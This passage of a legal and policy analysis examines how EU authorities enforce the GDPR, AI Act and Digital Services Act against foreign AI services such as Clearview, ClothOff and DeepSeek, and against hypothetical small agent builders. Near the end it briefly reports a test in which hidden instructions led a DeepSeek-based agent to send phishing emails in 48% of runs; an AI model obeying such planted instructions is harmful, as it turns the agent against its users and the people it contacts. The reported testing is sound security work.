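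A personal fine has the same weakness as a fine on the company. A director who lives in New York and owns nothing in Europe can ignore it. It would work better against a director who owns a home in Spain.

noyb turned to criminal law instead. On 28 October 2025 it filed a complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states create penalties beyond the ordinary fines, and Austria has used it to make some breaches a crime under section 63 of its Data Protection Act. Broadly, the section covers people who use unlawfully obtained personal data to enrich themselves unlawfully or to harm someone.

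The maximum sentence under section 63 is one year in prison, which limits where prosecutors could pursue a manager. One year is just enough for a European arrest warrant, which requires a maximum sentence of at least twelve months, although another member state may refuse the warrant if the conduct is not a crime there. The extradition agreement between the Union and the United States does not cover the offence because it requires a maximum of more than one year. A manager wanted in Austria would therefore be safe in New York but would risk arrest in Vienna, and perhaps in Paris.

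A private group's complaint against Clearview AI only asks prosecutors to act, and they would have to prove intent. As of early December 2026, they do not seem to have announced charges or a decision to drop the case. The title of PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* therefore overstates what has happened.

### Whether unpaid fines work in other ways

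The fines may still have closed the European market to Clearview, even if nobody ever pays them. An organisation in the Netherlands would be foolish to buy the product after the authority's warning. Similarly, Clearview suspended its service in Canada in July 2020 after a class action and criticism from the privacy commissioner, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action UK fine*.

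But Clearview does not need customers in a country to copy photographs of its residents. Closing the European market to Clearview may stop European police forces from searching the database, but American agencies can still search the European faces in it. Leaving the market would do more good with most agents, because the people at risk are usually the agent's users or, like the shopper in Lyon, customers of a business that uses it. The recruiters' agent that keeps files on engineers in Munich would be an exception.

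The fines do not seem to have put off customers elsewhere. Clearview has joined the US government's procurement marketplace, and Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* mentions several contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE. Any effect on investors is hard to separate from the company's troubles at home. Biometric Update reports that Clearview offered the plaintiffs in an Illinois privacy lawsuit 23% of the company because it could not find the cash. No European fine has put that much of the company at stake. An appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026, calling its benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. The plaintiffs may yet get more.

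Losing the German market would hurt the two founders in Belgrade far more than losing Europe has hurt Clearview, because most of their income comes from Germany. Travel restrictions would also matter more to them, since Hungary, Romania and Croatia are all within about two hours' drive of Belgrade, while a New Yorker can easily avoid Europe. Both founders would easily meet Wolfsen's test for personal liability, since each knows what the company does and can stop it. Still, a prosecutor is unlikely to seek a warrant over a missing notice in a chat window. Criminal law would be a realistic threat only if the founders did something like secretly selling the contents of their subscribers' inboxes.

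The founders may also hope to sell the company. A buyer with offices in the Union would ask about unpaid fines, because after a merger an authority might be able to collect them from the buyer. The buyer would probably deduct a €20,000 fine from the price, but an order to delete the company's data could end the sale.

These pressures would have little effect on founders who have no European customers, never travel to the Union and do not plan to sell. A fine is also a debt of the company, so unless the authority had pursued them personally, they could close the company and start another under a new name.

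## ClothOff: an operator behind an offshore company

Clearview has a known address in New York and a chief legal officer who answers reporters. The operator of ClothOff, a website that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, is harder to reach. The site formally belongs to AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company in the British Virgin Islands, and lawyers in two American cases have had trouble delivering court papers to whoever is behind the company.

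A ClothOff user uploads a picture of someone and receives a version without clothes. *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) also mentions options for changing the pose and swapping faces. Like many agents, ClothOff is a small AI service that private individuals use over the internet, though it is not an agent itself because it does not plan or operate other software. Its operator has no known presence in the Union.

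### What the Italian authority ordered

On 6 August 2025 the Garante sent the company a formal request for information about how it used personal data and how the manipulated pictures might affect people's reputations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. Liguori and Ciapparelli mention no reply.

At a hearing on 10 September, the Garante (2025) supported a change in the law that would let it inspect websites anonymously, including those that charge for access. Market surveillance authorities already have a similar power.

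On 1 October, eight weeks after the request, the Garante adopted urgent order no. 574. As Liguori and Ciapparelli explain, it found three main breaches of the GDPR:

1. The company had no effective measures to keep minors off the service or to stop users from uploading photographs of children.
2. It lacked proper technical and organisational measures for handling personal data, including biometric data about the people in the pictures. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, adds that it had no system for checking their consent.
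3. Its watermark, the word "Fake", was so faint that it was barely visible and easy to remove.

On the third point, the Garante also cited two AI Act recitals on labelling generated content, although the labelling duty did not start until August 2026.

The order immediately limited the company's use of Italian users' data. It bound only the company, so Italian internet providers had no duty under it to block the site. If the company disobeyed, the Garante could fine it, but the fine would be at least as hard to collect as Clearview's.

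The order also seems to leave a gap in protection for the woman in the photograph, who is most at risk but may never have visited the site. If a user in Madrid uploads a picture of a woman in Milan, a limit on Italian users' data does not clearly protect her. The GDPR itself may not cover her data, since the company offers her no service and making one fake picture is hardly monitoring. The Garante took a broader view and counted the handling of such people's data as a breach, which the company could have challenged on appeal.

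### Whether the service stayed online

ClothOff remained available, at least outside Italy. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*, published after the Italian order, reports that people could still use it on the web and through a Telegram bot, although both main app stores had removed the app and most social platforms had banned it.

There is only indirect evidence on whether Italians can still open ClothOff. On 18 December 2025 the Garante adopted a warning about deepfake services, published in the official gazette as Garante Privacy's *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2025). According to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the authority singled out ClothOff again, along with Grok and ChatGPT, which suggests it believed Italians could still open the site. The article also describes Italy as having "temporarily blocked" ClothOff in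 October, but this probably refers to the order on data. Nobody seems to have published a test from an Italian connection, so it is still possible that ClothOff blocked Italian visitors itself, as Luka did.

The December warning is addressed, according to its title, to users of such services. This was a sensible change of target because Italian authorities can reach users who live in Italy. Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content* (2026) reports that the warning also covered providers and that the Garante was working with the Irish authority on Grok. Grok's owner has an establishment in Ireland, whereas ClothOff has no known establishment in the Union.

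In a July 2026 summary of its 2025 work, the Garante (2026) still describes the measure against ClothOff as a provisional limit. No final decision or fine seems to have become public by early December 2026.

### Who runs ClothOff

The Garante had a company's name, which is enough to write an order. But public records in the British Virgin Islands generally do not show who owns a company, and a company there may have no staff or money of its own.

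The best public lead on who runs ClothOff came from *The Guardian*, which linked it to a brother and sister in Minsk, Belarus, as recounted by Indicator, a publication about digital deception. In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey named both siblings and the offshore company in a lawsuit. She says a classmate used ClothOff to turn a beach photograph from her Instagram account into a nude. According to the radio station New Jersey 101.5, her complaint also describes the use of ClothOff on pictures of 21 girls aged 11 to 17 in Spain in 2023. No court seems to have decided whether the siblings run the service.

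A clinic at Yale Law School is helping with the case, which seeks an order to delete all the images and close the service. The first difficulty is serving the defendants, which means delivering the court papers in a way the law recognises. A court normally cannot give judgment against defendants who have not been served. TechCrunch says that finding the defendants has been a challenge, and Indicator expects their location to be the biggest obstacle in the case.

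The girl's lawyers had already sued the people who used the app. These defendants were easy to find, but her lawyer told Indicator that people in such cases invoke their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, because the claims rely partly on child pornography laws. That makes it very hard to learn about the service from them.

Earlier, in August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that make fake nudes. Ars Technica's *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* reports that his office had tried and failed to serve ClothOff. According to Mantzarlis (2026), *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Chiu's office had served eight defendants by February 2026. Two had settled, and he expected default judgments against at least three others, which a court can give when a defendant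 does not answer. Eleven of the original sites had closed, at least in California.

That is a respectable result for a city government, and it suggests that a determined lawyer can reach many operators of such sites. But it took a year and a half, and ClothOff seems to have escaped. Other victims cannot name the service that made the pictures. In Pennsylvania, parents and daughters sued a private school and several AI companies over fake images of at least 59 girls. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* describes the companies as unnamed.

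### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

The EU's July amendment to the AI Act added two prohibitions to Article 5(1), and both have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoonish depictions or nudes that don't show an identifiable person. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material.

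A company may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce such material. The ban also covers general image tools, but only if users can repeatedly obtain the material without significant technical modification, in a way the provider could have foreseen, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it sees or hears about.

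The recitals give examples of safeguards: removing harmful pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and letting people report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. What is reasonable depends on the system, because a provider that runs a tool on its own website can watch for misuse, while one that has released a model for download has fewer ways to correct it.

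This test leaves much to judgment, since "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold and the state of the art keeps changing. The Commission has opened draft guidelines for comment, according to *Ue blocca i deepfake sessuali senza consenso* (Gravin, 2026).

None of this uncertainty helps ClothOff, because the service is designed to undress people. In a statement to Fox News, quoted by Indicator, ClothOff said it blocks attempts to make images of "minors or non-consenting individuals". But under the recitals, a tool meant for intimate pictures needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, and the Garante had found no such check. If ClothOff still works as it did in 2025 and still serves people in the Union, it is almost certainly illegal.

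The ban makes the legal case simpler than it was under the GDPR, because an authority no longer has to ask whose data the company handled or who it offered a service to. But the authority still has to find someone to punish. The maximum fine is also hard to work out, because for a small company it depends on turnover, and nobody outside ClothOff seems to know its turnover. If turnover were €3 million, the maximum fine would be €210,000.

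The ban on using such systems also has a limited effect, because it applies to deployers, and the AI Act does not count someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes as a deployer. The ban therefore does not cover a schoolboy who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home, though he may well be committing a crime under national law.

In Italy, the national cybersecurity agency has the power to punish breaches of the AI Act. Cavalli (2026), in *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo*, points out that the prime minister appoints the agency's director, and reports that nine in ten nudify sites were still open as the ban began. A day or two is too short to judge enforcement, but the operators had known the date since July, and most evidently saw no reason to leave.

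### Measures that do not need the operator

If nobody can find the operator, an authority can turn to the companies whose services the operator uses. Each measure it can take through them has a fairly obvious workaround.

| Measure | Who has to act | How the operator can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from app stores | Apple and Google | Offer the service on the web |
| Blocking in one country | Internet providers there | Use a new web address or a Telegram bot |
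| Seizure of the web address | The registry for that ending, such as .com | Register an address with another ending |
| Refusing payments | Card networks and payment companies | Bill under another name or take cryptocurrency |
| Refusing hosting | Server companies | Move to another host |
| Refusing advertising | Social networks and search engines | Advertise on less strict sites |

ClothOff has survived removal from the app stores and bans on most social platforms. A whistleblower told *Der Spiegel* that ClothOff spent most of its marketing budget on Telegram channels, sexual forums on Reddit and the message board 4chan, according to Ars Technica. The removals and bans may still have kept some people from using ClothOff, especially children who would have found it in an app store, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

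Internet providers block a site by stopping their customers' devices from finding or reaching its address. Users can get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Beeble's *The Digital Kill Switch* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells encrypted email, reports that the Garante has asked the Italian government for the power to block deepfake platforms. An Italian bill published by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, states that victims have no urgent administrative procedure designed for deepfakes and have to use one meant for something else.

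The new ban may fill part of the gap. Under the law on product checks, a website can be restricted if there is a serious risk and no other effective means of dealing with it, and the ban makes both conditions easier to meet. The recitals to the July amendment describe systems of this kind as a "severe risk" to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the fact that the operator cannot be found is a good argument that nothing else would work. The Italian agency could therefore probably seek a block on ClothOff now, though no such order seems to be public yet.

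Seizing a web address has a wider effect, because it removes the site from that address everywhere. American authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) dates the seizure to June. Italpress' *Deepfake a sfondo sessuale, oscurata una piattaforma illecita* (2026) reported that a sexual deepfake platform was blocked at about the same time, possibly as part of the same operation. Seizure works well for American authorities when an address ends in .com, because an American company runs that registry. European authorities would need the cooperation of that company or of an American court.

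Payment companies could probably hurt these sites more than any block could, since a site that cannot collect money has little reason to stay open. But figures on how often payment companies cut off such sites, or how quickly the sites replace them, are hard to find. Chiu has asked technology companies "adjacent to and facilitating this trade" to do more, which suggests he does not think their voluntary efforts are enough.

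The Commission has also begun questioning intermediaries. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google, Apple and Meta for information, Eunews' *UE, scure su deepfake sessuali e richieste alle Big Tech* (2026) reports. It asked how they assess the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps, according to Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026). All three have European offices and will presumably answer.

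### Anonymous builders of ordinary agents

The two founders in Belgrade could register a company in the British Virgin Islands as easily as ClothOff's owners did. Their product would still fall under EU law, but the founders would be harder to find. They would also lose most of their business. The Hamburg firm needs an invoice from a company it can identify and the Lyon shop needs a data processing contract, so neither is likely to buy from an anonymous seller.

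Private individuals who subscribe to the inbox agent pay by card and may never ask who runs it. But if the agent is a wrapper, its builder has an account with a model company, which knows at least how the builder pays. ClothOff probably has no such account, because the large model companies forbid the kind of pictures it makes and running its own model would be safer. The New Jersey complaint alleges that several similar sites use ClothOff's API. If so, closing one of those sites would achieve little, but closing ClothOff would disable them all.

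The ban itself could affect an ordinary builder that adds image generation to its product. Suppose the Belgrade company lets the Lyon shop's customers upload a photograph and see themselves in a dress. Under the recitals, the ban doesn't cover such try-on tools as long as they expose no intimate parts. But if a customer could upload a stranger's photograph and get a nude by rewording the request, the company would need adequate safeguards. The model company's filters would help, but the Belgrade company would still have to test them in its own product and act on reports of abuse.

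Much of the effort against ClothOff was made because the harm was so grave. Newspapers investigated it, a whistleblower came forward, and a law clinic took a victim's case. No one would do as much over an inbox agent with an incomplete privacy policy, and its faults would hardly pose the serious risk that a blocking order requires. An authority that could not find the builder would do better to ask the company that provides the model who pays for the account.

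## DeepSeek: the Digital Services Act and removal from app stores

The company behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was easy to find. It replied to the Garante within a day, saying that EU law did not apply to it. Authorities in several member states then tried different ways of dealing with a company that had a known address but no establishment in the Union. In June 2025 the Berlin data protection authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

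DeepSeek trains its own models, so it is not a wrapper. Its chatbot gained millions of users within days, although the company was small. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) puts its staff at fewer than 200 when its R1 model made it famous in January 2025.

### The Italian order

The Garante wrote to two DeepSeek companies on 28 January 2025, asking what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China. The consumer group Euroconsumers had alerted the regulator. Its head of litigation says in IAPP's *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* that the group chose Italy first because the Garante had acted in earlier cases and would probably take this one.

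The companies answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not cover their use of data. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that officials found the app gone from both Apple's and Google's stores, and that the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. But the website still worked, and existing users could log in as usual. The site displayed a message attributing difficulties with new registrations to "large-scale malicious attacks".

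The Garante concluded from this that the companies "unquestionably" offered the service to people in Italy. It ordered them to stop using those people's data immediately. It also found that they had not cooperated properly, informed users adequately, given a legal ground for each use of data, kept the data secure or appointed a representative in the Union.

"Unquestionably" is too strong for this evidence. A website that opens in Italy does not by itself meet the GDPR's targeting test, and the privacy policy was only in English. The companies' letter was better evidence, since they could hardly have removed the app from the Italian stores without having offered it there. The Berlin authority later made a stronger case, pointing out that the app had German descriptions in both German stores and could be used in German.

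DeepSeek had taken the app down before the Garante issued its order. The order bound only the two companies and did not require internet providers to block the website. Disobeying it could lead to a fine and a criminal penalty under Italian law, but Italy would have to enforce them in China. Christakis and Raj found that the ban was still in force a year later.

### A representative in Vienna and a return to South Korea

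Authorities in 13 European countries looked into DeepSeek, and several warned the public not to type personal data into it. On 21 May 2025 the Greek authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative under the GDPR, and a week later the company reported that it had chosen Prighter, a firm in Vienna. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results from demands where the breach and the remedy are both clear. They are probably right, but appointing a representative is also one of the easiest demands to meet, since DeepSeek did not have to change its product or move any data out of China.

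South Korea got much more from DeepSeek. Its regulator wrote to the company on 31 January, and DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected Korean law when it launched. On 15 February DeepSeek withdrew the app from the Korean stores, though existing users could keep using it. The company then added an age check, let users keep their messages out of training, and stopped sending users' messages to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. The app returned on 28 April.

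Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek feared the Korean regulator more because it had once ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawful data. They also think Korea may have been a more valuable market than any single European country, and accept that a small company may not have had enough staff to answer everyone. Procedure may have mattered too, since the Korean regulator suspended only new downloads and offered a way to restore them, whereas the Garante banned the service two days after its first letter. But by then DeepSeek had told the Garante that the law did not apply, which left little to negotiate.

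### The notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin authority asked DeepSeek to remove its app from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, could have fined the company but decided against it because she could not have enforced the fine in China, according to The Edge Singapore.

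Instead, on 27 June she sent notices under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act to the Irish companies that run the two stores. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) said that both companies had to decide quickly whether German users should lose access to the app. She had coordinated the step with three other German data protection authorities and informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the Act in Germany.

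Kamp complained that DeepSeek transferred data to China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, doubts that this was the right charge. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from people in the Union does not "transfer" it in the legal sense. The Garante had accepted the same argument from Luka, and in DeepSeek's case it relied on the duty to keep data secure. The Berlin charge may still be partly sound, because Kamp also mentioned "Chinese data processors". If DeepSeek passes users' messages to a separate company, as the Korean regulator found, that may well count as a transfer. But she did not name such a company in her public statement.

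Neither store removed the app. By August 2025 Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Christakis later wrote that both companies had declined, so either Apple had replied by then or he counted its silence as a refusal. If Apple never replied, it probably broke the Digital Services Act, because a store must tell whoever sent a notice what it has decided.

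At the end of January 2026, DeepSeek's app was still in both German stores. The contents page of the Berlin data protection commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, lists the case as a block that the authority had "requested". DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated that February, still names the Hangzhou company as responsible for users' data. No removal by the stores, fine or end to the Italian ban seems to have become public by early December 2026.

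### How a notice differs from an order

Anyone can send a notice under Article 16, including a competitor or an unhappy customer. The sender must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location (such as the URL of the app's store page), provide a name and email address, and confirm that the claims are made in good faith. An app can count as illegal content even if its code is lawful, because the Act's definition includes information that breaks the law in relation to an activity, such as providing a service.

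The store must confirm receipt of the notice, consider it carefully and objectively, and report its decision, but it does not have to agree. The pressure to agree comes from the liability rules, which protect a host from responsibility for illegal content only if it does not know about the content or removes it promptly after finding out. But under Article 16, a notice gives the host this knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Specialists disagree about whether DeepSeek made any transfers at all, so Google probably took little risk by refusing.

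An order under Article 9 comes from a court or an authority with the power to make one.

| | Notice (Article 16) | Order (Article 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue it | Anyone | A court or a competent authority |
| What it must contain | Reasons, exact location, sender's details, confirmation of good faith | Legal basis, reasons, exact location, issuing authority, ways to appeal |
| What the store must do | Make a decision and report it | Comply if the order is valid, and report what it has done |
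| Where the developer can object | With the store, a dispute settlement body or a court | In court |

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises Christakis's case against the Berlin notice. He thinks the notice pushed Apple and Google into judging a difficult privacy dispute. He also thinks such non-binding notices could make an app "illegal" in one country while it remains acceptable in the next. He would use the GDPR's powers against companies that cooperate or have a base in the Union. For companies that neither cooperate nor have a base there, he proposes an order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act as a last resort.

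An order would be fairer to the developer, since a court could review it. But Article 9 regulates only the form and handling of an order, and the power to issue one must come from another law. The GDPR gives data protection authorities powers over companies that decide how to use personal data or that use it for someone else. An app store does neither with the messages people send to DeepSeek, so Kamp may have had no power to order the app's removal. Market surveillance authorities can order removal, but only as a last resort against a serious risk.

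The Commission has another way to put pressure on the large stores, because it supervises them directly under the Digital Services Act. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission used the Act in December to question Google, Apple and Meta about apps that make fake nudes. A demand like this concerns a whole category of apps, so it could affect small developers whom no authority has identified. It works best for a category that is plainly illegal, since a store would find an incomplete privacy policy much harder to spot.

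### When the Act covers a foreign builder directly

Because the app stores fell under the Digital Services Act, Kamp did not need to show that DeepSeek itself did. A builder may have its own duties under the Act if it provides an "intermediary service", which broadly means carrying or storing other people's information. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), some duties apply to every intermediary, others apply only to hosts, and further duties apply to online platforms.

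Under Articles 2 and 3, the Act applies to a foreign intermediary if it lets people in the Union use its service and has a "substantial connection" to the Union. That connection can come from directing activities at a member state, for instance by offering the app in that country's store, or from having a significant number of users relative to a member state's population. The Act sets no threshold for a significant number. Twenty thousand users would be about 3.5% of Malta's population but only about 0.02% of Germany's, so a company could become subject to the Act because its app is popular in Malta, even if it never targeted the country. A website does not have a substantial connection merely because people in the Union can open it.

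A company that meets this test and has no establishment in the Union must appoint a legal representative under Article 13, in a member state where it offers the service. Article 13 does not exempt small companies. The representative needs enough authority and resources to deal with regulators, who can hold it liable for the company's breaches. A careful representative will therefore charge for that risk, as under the AI Act.

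Article 56 still gives the company a good reason to appoint a representative, because the member state where the representative is based then supervises the company. If the company appoints nobody, every member state may act against it, though an authority that intends to do so must first inform the others and the Commission, and the states must avoid punishing the same conduct twice. The other two laws don't provide this advantage. Under the GDPR, appointing Prighter in Vienna did not stop the Berlin authority from acting a month later, and the AI Act gives the representative's state no exclusive power. If the Belgrade company ran an intermediary service open to the whole Union, it could choose a representative in Ljubljana and deal mainly with the Slovenian regulator.

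The Act reduces the other duties for firms with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million:

- Article 15 frees them from publishing yearly reports on the content they remove.
- Article 19 frees small online platforms from most of the additional duties of platforms, including those on complaint systems, advertising and the protection of minors.
- Article 29 frees small marketplaces from checking the identity of the traders who sell through them.

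The Belgrade company has two founders, so it easily qualifies. It would still need contact points for authorities and users, clear terms of service and, if it counted as a host, a way for people to report illegal content. It would also have to give reasons for removing anything. The maximum fine under the Act is 6% of worldwide turnover, or €36,000 for this company.

### Whether an agent is an intermediary service

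The Digital Services Act does not mention chatbots or agents, and its categories fit them badly. A host stores information that users supply, but a language model generates its answers. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) considers the Act better suited than the AI Act to generative AI's role as a medium, but cites lawyers who do not find its wording a clear fit.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform, and that both are forms of hosting. ChatGPT searches the web, stores what users type, and lets them create and share their own versions of the chatbot, called custom GPTs. The paper adds that a recital of the AI Act already describes chatbots that search the web as a possible form of search engine.

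The Commission took up only part of this view. In October 2025 it said that large AI models could fall under the Act if a company built them into a service the Commission had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT itself, Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. It classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because the service responds to users' questions, including by searching the web (paraphrased in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*).

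Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the Union use ChatGPT's search function. They note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that it is still unclear whether the chat function could ever be designated separately. According to CyberInsider, ChatGPT already had to follow the Act's general rules before it was designated. This matters more to small builders than the designation does, because it means a service does not need 45 million users to fall under those rules.

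Suppose the Belgrade company offers three products. The first is an agent that only answers its user, like the customer-service agent on the Lyon shop's website. Lorente and Gardhouse would probably call it a host because it stores the shopper's messages. They argue that users implicitly ask for storage when a service cannot work without it. By that reasoning, an online bank or a tax calculator would also be a host, which the legislators can hardly have meant. The shopper wants a refund and has not asked anyone to store anything. The narrower reading seems better for this agent, although the inbox agent would be a closer case if it kept a searchable archive of its subscriber's mail.

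The result may change if the agent can search the whole web. A research agent that answers questions on any subject by searching websites comes close to the Act's definition of a search engine, even if it has 300 users and buys its search results from another company. Lorente and Gardhouse would also include chatbots that answer only from what their models learned in training. Their reading is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires searches of websites, and it would make almost every wrapper a search engine.

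The second product is a site where users write instructions for their own agents and publish them for others to use. Unless publishing is only a minor feature of another service, the site is an online platform because it stores what users supply and makes it available to the public. The Commission treats Reddit and Roblox as platforms for this reason, and Lorente and Gardhouse consider custom GPTs platform-like for much the same reason.

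The third is an agent that posts on other companies' platforms, such as one that answers complaints under the Lyon shop's Facebook posts. Facebook stores and publishes the replies, and the shop holds the account. The Belgrade company is not an intermediary for the replies, but Facebook can delete them or suspend the account under its terms. Facebook must then explain its decision to the shop, which would have to pass the explanation on to the Belgrade company.

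| Product | Likely position under the Act | Main duties of the Belgrade company |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that answers one user | Probably outside | None |
| The same, with a search of the whole web | Possibly a search engine | Representative, contact points, clear terms |
| Site where users publish agents | Online platform | The same, plus handling notices and giving reasons |
| Agent that posts on other platforms | The platform is the intermediary | None, but the platform's terms apply |

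### What a small developer can do about a wrongful removal

DeepSeek's product was famous, so removing it would have annoyed many of the stores' customers. Hardly anyone would be annoyed if Google removed an unknown inbox agent from Belgrade, so if a competitor reported the agent as a breach of the GDPR, Google's easiest course would be to take it down.

The Act gives the developer some protection. Under Article 17, the store must give its reasons, including the facts it relied on, the legal ground or contract term, and whether it acted on a notice. The developer then has at least six months to complain to the store free of charge, and the store may not use software alone to decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, the developer can go to a certified dispute settlement body at little or no cost. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decision does not bind the store.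 The developer can also sue. The exemptions for small platforms do not apply, because both stores are very large platforms.

None of these steps restores the app while the complaint is pending, so a developer who wins after three months has lost three months of new customers. A store must also suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices, but a single notice from a competitor may be enough to get an app removed.

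A Serbian developer can probably use these rights, since the store offers its service in the Union and the Act gives the rights to anyone who uses the service. A store might argue that the developer cannot, because the Act covers services offered to users in the Union. No court seems to have decided the point.

A complaint under the GDPR may weaken the protection. In *Russmedia*, a case about a fake advertisement on a classified-ads website, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2025 that the website's operator was itself responsible for personal data in the advertisement and could not rely on the usual liability exemption for hosts. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe’s Rules for Online Speech* warns that complainants could now argue that a platform should not notify the person who posted something or let them appeal.

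The ruling probably matters less for app stores, since DeepSeek's users send their data to DeepSeek and the store's listing contains none of it. It could matter a great deal for the site where users publish agents. If a user published an agent that imitated a former girlfriend, using her name and details of her health, the Belgrade company might be responsible for that data even if it had not known about it.

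### Products that no store distributes

Even if Apple and Google had agreed with Kamp, Germans could still have used DeepSeek in a browser, as Italians could in January 2025. Many agents have no app. The customer-service agent runs on the shop's website, and the CV-screening agent has a login page. An authority could send a notice to the company that rents out the servers, which is also a host, but that company often cannot remove one unlawful function without switching off the whole product.

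Removing the app would also have left DeepSeek's models in circulation. The company published R1 under a licence that lets anyone download, change and run it. Christakis and Raj report that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, while European authorities were investigating the company. If the Belgrade company ran one of these models on its own server, no shopper's data would go to China, and the Berlin authority's main objection would no longer apply.

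Other risks would remain. In 2025 a US government centre tested DeepSeek's models on its own machines. According to Christakis, it found that hidden instructions made an agent built on DeepSeek V3.1 send phishing emails in 48% of tests, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 never did. Both models are old now, but a builder may keep using a downloaded model for years, and shoppers would have no reason to suspect it was DeepSeek's.

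Christakis and Raj still think that regulation has kept DeepSeek's share of Western markets low. It plausibly had some effect, particularly where governments banned the app from officials' devices. But anyone in Germany could still install it, and Western users had many other good chatbots, so it is hard to tell how much the data protection authorities contributed. DeepSeek did far better where American services were less of an alternative, with 89% of the market in China and 43% in Russia.

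App stores have no influence over products that companies sell by direct contract. The Hamburg firm found the CV-screening agent through a salesman or a search engine, signed a contract and received a login, so there is no public listing to report. The model company could cut off the builder's access if an authority knew which model the agent used. Otherwise, an authority that wanted to stop the agent quickly would have to order the Hamburg firm to stop using it.

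## Serbia, Ukraine and other candidate countries as places to build from

Serbia, the Belgrade company's home country, has promised to adopt all EU law, while DeepSeek's home country, China, has no plan to adopt it. Serbia is a candidate country, which means that the member states have formally accepted it as a possible future member. Until it joins, a founder there can work in the same time zone as customers in Hamburg, but EU inspectors have no powers over the office. Some people see this as an invitation to regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a location for its lighter rules or weaker enforcement.

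### What candidate status changes

A candidate negotiates with the Union chapter by chapter, showing in each area that it can adopt and apply EU law. Moldova applied in March 2022, became a candidate that June and opened negotiations two years later, according to Ciobanu's *#EUexplained. Artificial Intelligence*. Moldova has 33 chapters to negotiate.

The AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act are regulations, which apply directly in every member state. A directive sets a goal and leaves each state to write its own law. *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis* (Krivokapić and Muftić, 2026), a paper for the Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation, explains that a candidate can copy a directive into national law years before it joins, but cannot make a regulation directly applicable until it is a member. The Union designed its negotiating procedure when most EU law consisted of directives,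 and it has published no official guidance on preparing for regulations.

Candidate status therefore changes little for the Belgrade company. The AI Act does not apply if the company sells its customer-service agent to a shop in Niš that serves only Serbians. If it sells the agent in Hamburg, the Act applies as it would to a company in Texas.

Serbian authorities are also outside the networks through which authorities in the Union share cases. Under the GDPR, a German data protection authority can require help from its French counterpart, but it can only ask the Serbian one. It would have some basis for asking, since Serbia and the other candidates discussed here belong to Convention 108, a Council of Europe data protection treaty under which authorities share information. That could help the German authority find out who runs a Serbian company, but it would not help collect a fine.

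### Serbia's draft AI law

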